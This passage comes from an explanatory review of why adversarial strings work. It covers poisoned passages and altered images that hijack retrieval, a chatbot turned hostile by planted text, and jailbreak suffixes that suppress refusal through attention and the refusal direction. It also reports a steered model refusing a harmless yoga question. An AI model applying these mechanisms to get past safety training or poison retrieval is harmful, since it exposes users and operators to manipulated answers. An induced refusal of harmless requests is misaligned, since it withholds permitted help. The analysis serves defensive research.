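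Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because it makes the real passages more similar to the queries too. In a set of texts with average similarity c, a point in the direction of the mean has an average similarity of √c to the texts, so its advantage over an ordinary member is √c − c. This advantage should matter more when similarities vary little from query to query, because fewer real passages will then beat the central point by chance. The table gives a rough calculation for the five cosine models, using the similarity between queries and unrelated messages as a stand-in for c.

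| Model | c | Advantage (√c − c) | Standard deviation of similarity | Advantage ÷ standard deviation | Success with 10 passages per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | 0.166 | 0.24 | 0.028 | 8.6 | 79% |
| E5 | 0.685 | 0.14 | 0.021 | 6.8 | 70% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 0.23 | 0.047 | 5.0 | 45% |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.062 | 1.8 | 38% |
| MPNet (cosine version) | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.064 | 0.5 | 27% |

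Ranking the models by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by vulnerability, whereas c alone would put E5 first and Arctic third. Five models are too few to establish the relationship, and c should be calculated from pairs of queries. But the calculation suggests that a central position helps a text most when the other texts are all about equally far from the query.

Researchers have also tried to reduce crowding directly. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* describes training a small Qwen3 model with a penalty that lowered its average cosine similarity from 0.80 to 0.14 on one collection, with no loss of search quality. The model did not consistently handle misspelt and reworded queries better. The experiment did not test planted passages, so we still don't know whether crowding causes the weakness that Ben-Tov and Sharif found.

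Models that rank by the dot product have a different weakness, because the dot product grows with the length of the passage's vector. A long vector can therefore score higher than a short one that is better aligned with the query. For example, if the query and the correct passage are both (1, 0), the correct passage scores 1, but a vector of length 3 at 60 degrees from the query scores 1.5.

Contriever is the extreme case. In Contriever-MS, a version trained on MS MARCO, the query about the cowboy's horse scored 2.4 with itself, 2.0 with the correct answer and 4.3 with the planted passage. No passage could be closer to the query than the query itself, so the planted passage scored higher because its vector was longer. When Ben-Tov and Sharif penalised long vectors in the search, the attack's success against Contriever-MS dropped sharply once the lengths approached those of real passages.

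The most successful attacks in the main table are therefore the weakest evidence that strings rank highly because they match the centre of a topic. Many earlier studies used Contriever, so they probably also exaggerated how vulnerable search systems are. But the dot product doesn't always lead to such extreme results. The dot-product version of MPNet was much harder to attack, and Ben-Tov and Sharif don't know what keeps its vectors shorter.

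Results for newer models are mixed. With ten passages per topic, Ben-Tov and Sharif reached 43% of unseen queries in Qwen3-Embedding (0.6 billion parameters), 53% in GTE-ModernBERT and 20% in Stella (1.5 billion). *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports much lower rates for larger models, using 50 passages and broad sets of queries. The planted passages reached the top 20 for 0.3% to 11% of queries in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and for none in a 7-billion-parameter GTE model, compared with 89% to 99.5% in Contriever.

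These studies used different models, strings and queries, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The low figures also came from an older search method. A similar method averaged 16% in Ben-Tov and Sharif's topic tests, compared with 61% for their own. Without a calculation for the exact means, we can't tell whether the larger models have less useful centres or the search failed to reach them.

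### Hubs

Search systems can return some items too often even without an attacker. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found that several video search systems returned a few videos, known as hubs, extremely often and others never. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) looks for hubs in text embeddings by counting how many times each item appears among the ten nearest neighbours of all the others. The average count is always ten, but a hub's count is far higher. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) studies the opposite problem, content that search systems return too rarely, and points out that planted passages and these blind spots both arise because the geometry of the embeddings, not just relevance, determines the results.

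*A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) explains that hubs tend to lie near the overall mean. This is because a point's average squared distance to the dataset equals its squared distance from the mean plus the dataset's spread, the same split that complicated the GPT-2 comparison. The spread is the same for every point, so the points closest to the mean are closest to the others on average.

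This advantage becomes very large in a space with many dimensions. In the earlier example with 768 dimensions, a typical point lies 27.7 from the mean but 39.2 from another typical point. A point at the mean can therefore be the nearest neighbour of almost every point, even though no ordinary point lies near it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, confirmed on real embeddings that the region around the mean is almost empty. They placed vectors there directly, without generating them from text. When the added vectors increased a database's size by about 1%, those at the overall mean took about 30% of the places in the top ten results, while those at the means of more than 3,000 clusters took 68% to 81% in one collection and 30% to 59% in two others.

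The overall mean becomes less useful as a database grows, because more queries have a real neighbour closer than the mean. Cluster means are much less affected. In a test with clusters of about 100 texts, the cluster mean was the nearest neighbour for more than 74% of vectors by cosine similarity, even in a database of 100,000. Li and colleagues also found that hubs weaken when a few directions contain most of the variation. They call this anisotropy, but Ben-Tov and Sharif use the same term for a different property, the crowding they measured.

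Queries and passages often occupy somewhat different regions of the embedding space. On several collections, Li and colleagues did better with the means of queries from other public datasets than with the means of the stored passages. The centre of the texts about a topic may therefore not be the best target for an attack on that topic.

### When the input can change smoothly

An attacker can adjust images and sounds much more precisely than text, because they can change by tiny amounts while text has to change by whole tokens. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, used systems that put images and captions in the same embedding space, so that users can search for images with text. They changed an image slightly to move its vector toward the mean of 100 captions. In the model ImageBind, one such image became the top result for 21,136 of 25,000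 test captions, while the strongest natural hub was the top result for 102.

The altered image could match so many captions because it was, on average, more similar to them than their own pictures were. Its average cosine similarity to the captions was 0.392, while ordinary images averaged 0.311 with their own correct captions. The average similarity between the centre of the captions and the individual captions was higher still, at 0.454.

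Zhang and colleagues also compared different definitions of the centre. When they aimed at the mean of the captions, the image was the top result for 85.1% of captions on average. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the captions, did about equally well (85.3%), but the medoid, the most central real caption, reached only 11.8%. In the terms of the psychological theories, an attacker does much better aiming at a prototype, here an average that matched no actual caption, than at even the most central exemplar.

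Smooth inputs don't explain all of this success. The collection had only 5,000 images, compared with 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO. Captions and images also tend to occupy separate regions of the embedding space, so ordinary images don't match their captions very closely and altered images can easily outrank them. When the queries were images instead of captions, the altered images ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries, although they still appeared in the top ten for most.

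The success of Zhang and colleagues' attacks on narrow topics depended on how they defined a topic. The altered image was the top result for 28.6% of captions when a topic consisted of all captions containing a certain word, and for 100% when it was a cluster found by k-means. K-means groups captions that are already close together, so the 100% result is weak evidence about whether human categories have useful centres. Topics defined by a word are a fairer test, and the result for them is consistent with Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that one passage usually covers only part of a topic defined by a noun.

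### From a search result to an answer

An embedding model learns to place queries near matching passages, and the search system then ranks passages by similarity. A chat model learns to predict text, and no rule in its training makes nearness to a mean decide the output. The search experiments show that strings can get close to some centres, but they can't show that a chat model uses those centres.

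In a case study, Ben-Tov and Sharif set up a chatbot that searched the Harry Potter books before answering, and planted ten passages with a hostile message about the main character. For 20 questions about him, the search step retrieved a planted passage 65% of the time, but the chatbot's answer turned negative only 35% of the time. Nearness in the embedding space determined which passages the chat model received, and its answer then depended on further processing that the embedding geometry doesn't describe.

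The embedding model also computes the planted passage's vector without any text from the user, so the only text besides the string is the short message. In the mixture calculation for nearest-class-mean classifiers, this corresponds to giving the string a weight close to 1, which is why aiming straight at the mean makes sense in a search system that uses cosine similarity. A string attached to a user's request has a smaller weight, so it may have to aim past the mean.

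## Do strings that work on many requests move a chat model toward a class mean?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a chat model in effect sorts requests into two classes, those it refuses and those it answers. Some short strings, mostly meaningless to a human reader, make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Researchers call them adversarial suffixes because they go at the end of a request. Many are also universal triggers, meaning that they work on requests that weren't used to find them. If the prototype explanation applies to chat models, these suffixes should move the hidden states of harmful requests toward the class mean for harmless ones.

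### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the two class means in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then recorded its hidden states at the template tokens, which are fixed markers between the user's request and the model's reply. For every layer and template token, they calculated

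r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

They kept the candidate vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests. This vector, called the refusal direction, is a difference-of-means direction like those for sentiment and truth.

Adding r to the hidden states of harmless requests made the models refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers removed the component along r from every hidden state, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

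With only two classes, these interventions can't show whether a model has prototypes or uses only the direction. Erasing the component along r sets it to zero regardless of where the harmless mean lies, and changes nothing orthogonal to r.

Arditi and colleagues also studied one suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length, and measured the cosine similarity between r and the hidden state at the last token. The similarity was high for the requests alone and stayed high with the random strings, but with the suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests. The prototype explanation predicts this drop, but the experiment measured only one direction, for one suffix in a small model.

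### Halfway to the harmless mean

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, measured how far attacks move requests between the two means. They took the last-layer hidden state at the last token for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and used PCA to reduce these states to the two dimensions along which they vary most. They calculated the centre of each group in this two-dimensional space, then added harmful requests altered by attacks that either attached a suffix or had another language model rewrite the request.

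The table expresses their distances as a percentage of the way from the harmful centre (0%) to the harmless centre (100%).

| Model | Unaltered requests | Failed suffixes | Successful suffixes | Failed rewrites | Successful rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 20% | 50% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 17% | 53% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 45% | 48% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49% | 52% | 57% | 55% |

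Successful suffixes moved requests about halfway toward the harmless centre in all four models. A nearest-class-mean rule puts its boundary at the midpoint. The search for each suffix stopped as soon as the suffix worked, so under that rule successful suffixes should fall just past the midpoint. They are all within three points of it, which modestly supports the rule. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment without stopping early and report that successful prompts still moved farther than failed ones.

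However, the boundary isn't sharp. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, failed suffixes moved requests almost as far as successful ones. In every model, even failed rewrites moved requests farther than successful suffixes did. One possible reason is that the researchers also counted off-topic replies as failures. A rewrite that lost the harmful part of a request would belong on the harmless side, and the model would be right to answer it.

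The map's two dimensions also contain only 50% of the variance in Llama 2 7B, so a suffix could move a request a long way in a direction that the map omits. Of the variance in the map, 86% lies between the harmful and harmless requests, which is about 43% of the total. That is far more than the 4% to 12% that Abrahao found between categories of tokens in most models, but the two sets of requests were similar in format and length, which removes much of the variation that real requests would have. In Gemma 7B, only 8% of the variance lay between the groups.

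### What predicts success on a new request

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied universal suffixes on a much larger scale. For each of four chat models, they made 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not designed for, giving 990,000 combinations per model. Another language model judged whether each attack had worked, and it agreed with a human checker on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000 replies.

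Let *h* be the hidden state of a request alone and *h*′ its hidden state with the suffix attached. The researchers split the shift into two parts:

push = *h*·r − *h*′·r

sideways shift = length of the part of (*h*′ − *h*) at right angles to r.

The push is how far the suffix moves the request away from refusal. They also recorded the request's starting position, *h*·r. They used a logistic regression to estimate how these quantities relate to the odds of success, accounting for differences in how easy requests are to attack and how strong suffixes are. The table gives the coefficients when all three quantities are in the same regression.

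| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position along r | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained (marginal R²) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.19 |

A coefficient of 1.06 means that an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^1.06, or about 2.9. The push has a coefficient of 3.61 in Llama 2, so the same increase multiplies the odds by about 37. The resulting probability can still be small. A typical suffix has about a 0.06% chance of working on a typical request in Llama 2 when every quantity is at its average, and one standard deviation of extra push raises this to about 2%.

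The effect of the starting position fits the prediction that success falls with an input's distance from the boundary. When Ball and colleagues analysed the starting position on its own, it had a clear effect only in Vicuna, but it became important in Qwen and Llama 2 once the regression also included the push. This is probably because a request that starts farther along r has more room to move back, so suffixes tend to push it more, and the two effects hide each other. A model that responded only to the final position (the starting position minus the push) would produce this pattern.

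These are correlations, so the push could partly be a by-product of whatever leads the model to answer. That is less of a worry here than for the GPT-2 triggers, because Arditi and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by moving hidden states along the same kind of direction.

Sideways movement should make no difference under a two-class nearest-mean rule, but it helped the attack in two models and hindered it in the other two. These effects were mostly much smaller than those of the push. When the researchers analysed the sideways shift alone, larger shifts were associated with more success in all four models. Strong suffixes probably move hidden states farther in every direction, so leaving the push out of the analysis makes its effect look like an effect of the sideways shift.

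The similarity of two requests barely predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, and practically none in Vicuna, whether it was measured with the chat model's hidden states or with a separate embedding model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others. An attack that depended on the details of one request should work best on similar requests, so this is good evidence that universal suffixes produce a shift that many requests share.

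The results support a direction, but they don't test whether the harmless mean matters, because the reported predictors don't include the distance from *h*′ to that mean. The sideways shift doesn't measure this distance. If a request lies 3 units to the side of the line through the two means and a suffix moves it 3 units sideways, it might end up on the line, as close to the harmless mean as its position along r allows, or 6 units away from the line. The sideways shift is 3 in both cases. If closeness to a prototype mattered, a suffix that moves the request onto the line should work better than one that moves it farther away, and averaging over both kinds could give the weak, mixed effects in the table.

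### How a suffix displaces the request

The suffix has to produce its shift through attention, and Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how. They made about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers first looked for the tokens through which a suffix affects the reply. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Blocking the template tokens almost always restored the refusal, while blocking other groups did so only occasionally. For most suffixes, blocking the template tokens still stopped over 60% of attacks when the researchers wrote an agreeable opening for the reply themselves. The suffix therefore does more than make the model begin with a word such as "Sure".

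The researchers then tested the same route in reverse by copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Most of what the suffix contributes is therefore present in a few hidden states just before the reply, where Arditi and colleagues had also looked for the refusal direction.

To measure how much of the attention output comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that an attention layer adds up one contribution from each earlier token. Let Y be the total output at the last template token, and let Y_T be the part that comes from a group of tokens T, such as the suffix. The dominance score of the group is

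dominance(T) = (Y_T·Y) / ‖Y‖².

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, but the suffix's score can exceed 1 if the request's contribution points partly against the total. For example, if the suffix contributes (5, 0) and the request contributes (−1, 1), the total is (4, 1). The suffix then scores 20/17, or about 1.18, and the request scores about −0.18.

In the upper half of the model's layers, these suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other added text, including random words, formatting instructions and handwritten attacks. In successful attacks, the request's own score was much lower than usual. In one example, the request's influence gradually disappeared after about the seventh layer.

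Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to be more universal. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance in layer 20 and the share of requests a suffix worked on was 0.55. A similar trend appeared when the researchers measured dominance only in attempts that ended in refusal, so high dominance isn't just a consequence of the model agreeing to answer. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, but dominance leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained.

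This is roughly what we would expect if a suffix mixes with the request and receives a large weight α. With α = 0.9, a string needs to lie only 56% of the way from the harmful mean to the harmless mean to bring an average harmful request to the midpoint. A large α also shrinks the differences between requests, to a tenth of their original size when α is 0.9, which may partly explain why similarity between requests mattered so little in Ball and colleagues' results. Success also depends on where the string lies, so a suffix with a large weight could still fail.

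But a dominance score differs from α. A score of 1 would mean that the suffix accounted for one layer's attention output, which the model then adds to the hidden state from the layer below. Ben-Tov and colleagues also say they analyze the size of the suffix's contribution and leave its relation to directions such as r for future work. So they show that suffixes outweigh the request, but not that the result lies near any class mean.

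Arditi and colleagues provide a possible link between the two findings. They identified the eight attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request. When the one suffix they tested was added, the heads attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to the refusal direction. A suffix might therefore lower the position along r mainly by drawing attention away from the harmful request, without resembling a harmless one.

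A defence provides the best evidence that captured attention helps cause the attacks. For every prompt, Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by attention, and cut the top 1% to a tenth of their size. On a set of attack prompts chosen so that about 60% succeeded without the defence, the success rate fell to 9% in Gemma 2, 16% in Qwen2.5 and 24% in Llama 3.1. Scores on two general tests fell by at most 2.2 points. The defence uses no class means, and it would weaken a suffix whether the suffix moved the model toward a class mean or only along a direction.

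### Where the altered requests end up

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found that requests with suffixes form a separate cluster between the harmful and harmless groups. If the suffixes moved requests to the harmless mean, these requests should lie among the harmless ones, or closer to the mean than real harmless requests do.

Studies that follow attacks through a model's layers conflict. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) used PCA to map 150 prompts of each type in Llama 2 7B. Successful attacks lay between the harmful and harmless groups at layer 5, but among the harmful requests by layer 15. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, report the opposite movement in four models, including Llama 2 7B. Their altered requests started near harmful ones and moved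 toward harmless ones in deeper layers.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the two studies measure closeness. The first used a two-dimensional map. Zhang and colleagues recorded which prompts in a fixed collection of harmless ones were nearest at each layer, a method that resembles exemplar theory more than prototype theory. A request can have harmless neighbours and still be far from the harmless mean, particularly since "harmless" covers topics as different as recipes and tax advice.

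Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, mapped seven families of attack in Llama 3.1 8B and found them in different regions, some overlapping with harmless requests. This makes it less likely that every successful attack reaches one common centre. But they warn that their three-dimensional maps cannot establish whether the attacks share a direction in the full space.

### Answered but still registered as harmful

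So far we have treated "harmful" and "refused" as the same class, but Arditi and colleagues noted that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

They took harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused, and checked whether each lay closer to harmful requests that the model refused or to harmless ones that it answered. At the last token of the user's request, these mismatched cases lay closer to the group with the same kind of content, so answered harmful requests lay closer to refused harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, only a few template tokens later, they lay closer to the group that got the same response.

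A nearest-class-mean rule would therefore give different answers at two neighbouring positions. The harmfulness and refusal directions also differ, and Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between them is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. The choice of examples to average therefore matters. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that a model refused with prompts it did not refuse.

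The clusters alone don't rule out that the model misjudges some requests by the time it reaches the last token. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". When they moved the hidden states of harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". When they moved them along the refusal direction, the answer generally stayed "No".

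This test has a weakness, because "No" is also a natural word for refusing. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The authors replied that the refusal direction seems mostly to carry the signal to produce refusal words, and that "refusal" mainly describes its effect. So the test gives good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, but weaker evidence about what the refusal direction represents.

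When Zhao and colleagues measured attacks in the same way, the attacked requests were generally on the "answered" side for refusal, but for some types of attack they stayed on the harmful side for harmfulness. A string can therefore change the class of the response while the model still represents the request as harmful. This must be true of suffixes in at least one sense, because a token in these models can attend only to the tokens before it, so a suffix cannot change the hidden states of the request. Any information about harm in those states remains, and the suffix can only affect how much it influences later tokens.

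Anyone proposing the prototype explanation therefore needs to specify which class means they have in mind. A suffix might move a request toward the mean for answered requests without making the request look harmless. Refusal may not be a single class either. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Tom Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. But moving hidden states along each of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how readily the model refused. Treating refusal as one class may therefore be good enough for predicting whether a model will refuse, even though it hides differences in how the model represents each kind.

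Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harmfulness and refusal together for three other types of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. The harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in late layers. At layer 27, requests wrapped in a role-play persona still registered as harmful but no longer activated refusal. Rewritten requests still activated refusal but no longer registered as harmful. Only requests disguised as computer code did neither, so they lay close to harmless requests on both measures. Chua and colleagues left out suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already studied them.

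The model answered the rewritten requests even though they activated refusal, which is hard to explain if position along the refusal direction decides the response. The choice of layer may be the reason. Chua and colleagues highlighted a layer where harmfulness and refusal are clearly separate, while Arditi and colleagues chose the vector that best controlled behaviour. Activations in a late layer might reflect refusal without having much influence on the reply.

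Chua and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each reply. In these averages, the persona and rewritten requests activated both harmfulness and refusal strongly and clustered with ordinary harmful replies. The disguised requests did so more weakly. The model kept writing, although we would expect it to break off and refuse at this point if nearness to the harmful mean decided its behaviour at every step. But the sample contained only successful attacks, so it would have excluded any replies that the model did break off.

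## Does a trigger carry over to other models, as shared prototypes would predict?

An attacker can find a trigger on one model (the source model) and try it on another. Models trained on similar text may arrange their categories in similar ways. If they do, a trigger that moves inputs toward a class mean in the source model should also move them toward the corresponding mean in the second model. The earlier calculation predicts perfect transfer if the models' hidden states, and the trigger's effects on them, differ only by rotation and scale. Real models match less closely, so the strength of the prediction depends on how similar they are, and in what respect.

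### Evidence that models converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. To compare two models, they gave both the same inputs and calculated the average share of each input's nearest neighbours that the models had in common. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models, given captions, also agreed more with image models, given the matching pictures, about which items were similar. But that agreement score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

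They also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Some models learn to tell pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. Under idealised conditions, the dot product of two vectors in such a model is

f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + constant,

where PMI is the pointwise mutual information of the two observations, the same measure that Wallace and colleagues used for words and labels. The constant cancels when we calculate a distance:

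‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = PMI(a, a) − 2PMI(a, b) + PMI(b, b).

The right-hand side depends only on the data, so all models of this type would have the same distances between inputs, and their class means would form the same arrangement. But chat models learn by predicting the next token, so the derivation does not directly apply to them.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the measured convergence comes from the measures themselves. Some measures give a positive score even to unrelated models, and the score rises with the number of dimensions in their vectors. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deep models because they have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, which destroys any real correspondence, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled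 data produced. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours in image and language models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

The prototype prediction requires models to share more than which reviews are neighbours. One model might place negative, neutral and positive reviews in tight groups at −2, 0 and 2 on a line, while another places the same groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every review can have the same neighbours in both models. But a large enough push from positive toward neutral reaches negative in the first model, while no push in that direction does in the second.

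Researchers still disagree about convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that shared structure beyond local neighbourhoods does survive calibration. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute such disagreements to different criteria for alignment. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the convergence may reflect spurious correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

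*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which has the most relevant results for chat models, compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer. Untrained models were more alike (0.864 on a scale from 0 to 1) than trained ones (0.612), so shared architecture, rather than shared learning, accounts for much of the similarity. A prototype would have to affect the model's answer, and the evidence for convergence is weaker in the layers that determine it.

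### The same string can be a different input

Two models with identical class means might still process a trigger differently, because their tokenisers can split the text into different tokens. A garbled word might be one token in one model and four in another. The search chose tokens for their effect in the source model, so a model that splits the text differently receives tokens that the search never tested. Chat models also surround requests with different template tokens, and suffixes act largely through those tokens.

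The other model may also give the trigger a different weight. A trigger that must make up more than a quarter of the mixture to work, like one in the earlier calculation, would succeed in a model that gives it 30% of the weight and fail in one that gives it 20%, even if the two models had identical means.

### Transfer between small models

In the earliest results, triggers transferred readily between models. For the inference task, Wallace and colleagues found single-word triggers using two classifiers and tested them on a third with different word vectors. The triggers lowered accuracy on entailment pairs by an average of 89 points in the source models and 90 points in the third. But all three classifiers were trained on the same dataset, in which words such as "nobody" predict the label. That correlation explains the transfer without shared prototypes.

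Question answering gave more mixed results. The table shows how often a trigger made each model select the attacker's false answer.

| Question type | Source model | Different architecture | Different word vectors | Reads characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

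The triggers had some effect even on the model that reads characters, so transfer does not require identical tokens. However, some tokens in the triggers seem to have helped only against the source model. Removing any token made a trigger weaker against that model, but removing some tokens raised the "why" trigger's success against the model with different word vectors from 49.7% to 72.9%.

The GPT-2 trigger transferred well to a version of GPT-2 about three times as large. The smaller model produced explicitly racist text in 63% of samples and the larger one in 58%. This was an easy test because the models belong to the same family. Subhash and colleagues also note that triggers transfer between models but treat the reason as an open problem.

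Soor and colleagues tested their four-token suffix for Qwen2-1.5B on two models from other families. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Task | Qwen2-1.5B (source) | Phi-1.5 | TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 17.2 | 28.9 | 2.3 |
| Inference | 5.5 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| Paraphrase | 28.1 | 45.3 | 40.6 |
| Yes/no questions | 16.4 | 0.8 | 14.1 |
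| Physical reasoning | 6.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The suffix sometimes lowered accuracy more on the other models than on its source. But the results for Phi-1.5 look odd, because three quite different suffixes, of four, six and ten tokens, lowered its accuracy by exactly the same amount on four of the five tasks. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 28% on paraphrase and from 57% to 43% on inference. Each pair of figures adds up to about 100%, as would happen if the model gave one answer to almost every input and the suffix switched it to the other. If so, the suffix changed a weak model's default answer, which is little evidence of where the model places paraphrases. With four worked examples in the prompt, the suffix had no effect on Phi-1.5's paraphrase accuracy.

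### Safety training matters more than family

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a widely used method for finding adversarial suffixes for chat models, and reported that suffixes found on open models also worked on others, including closed ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models. They searched for 20-token triggers that worked on 25 harmful requests, with up to 24 hours per search. They made three triggers for each source model or group of models, and measured how much each trigger raised the share of harmful replies.

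They began with the groups of source models that had worked best for Zou's team. Some of the resulting triggers worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The average increase in harmful replies was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. The Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling models had received safety training by preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better replies over worse ones. The other models had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, and triggers transferred to them more often, though not to all of them.

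Triggers for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa, although the two models belong to the same family and share a tokeniser and a chat template. This is weaker evidence against shared centres than it seems, because the triggers for the larger model barely worked even on that model, raising harmful replies by only 4 points.

In a more informative experiment, Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no chat training, to imitate the chat version's replies. Without triggers, the imitation gave harmful replies to 0.2% of harmful requests, compared with 0% for the chat version. Yet the search found strong triggers for the imitation within a few steps, while progress on the chat version was slow and erratic. The two models started from the same base and treat ordinary requests almost identically, but they presumably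 differ in how far, or in which direction, a harmful request has to move before the model answers it.

Triggers can sometimes transfer to preference-trained models. Meade and colleagues reproduced Zou's result for GPT-3.5-Turbo, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. The journal version of the study, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), has a milder title and calls triggers "not consistently transferable".

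### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made for Llama 3.2 1B worked on Qwen2.5 3B much more often than suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama. Matching class means alone cannot explain this difference, because a string that approaches a mean shared by both models should work equally well on both.

The asymmetry makes sense if the two models have similar means but different boundaries, because Llama 3.2 is stricter. Suppose both models place refused requests around 0 and answered requests around 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The lenient model answers any request past 1.5, and the strict model answers only those past 3. A suffix that shifts every request by *a* then succeeds with probability Φ(*a* − *b*), where *b* is the boundary.

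| Shift | Success on the lenient model | Success on the strict model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 69% |

To reach 69% success, an attacker needs a shift of 2 on the lenient model and 3.5 on the strict one. The suffix for the strict model then works on 98% of requests to the lenient model, but the suffix for the lenient model works on only 16% of requests to the strict one.

This is compatible with shared centres, but neither boundary is at the midpoint, so neither model follows the nearest-class-mean rule exactly. A shared refusal direction would explain the asymmetry equally well.

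Ball and colleagues' regressions suggest that Llama's suffixes act on Qwen in much the same way as Qwen's own. An increase of one standard deviation in the push away from refusal multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8 for Llama's suffixes and 21 for Qwen's own. Too few attacks using Qwen's suffixes succeeded on Llama to estimate the effect there.

Differences in strictness don't fully explain transfer. If they did, triggers from strict models should work well on lenient ones, but Meade and colleagues found no consistent transfer from the preference-trained models. Many of those triggers hardly worked on their source models, but that can't fully explain the lack of consistent transfer. In one of Ball and colleagues' experiments, the suffixes that the standard search produced for Llama 3.2 succeeded in only 1.4% of attempts on Llama itself.

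### Similar models share more weaknesses

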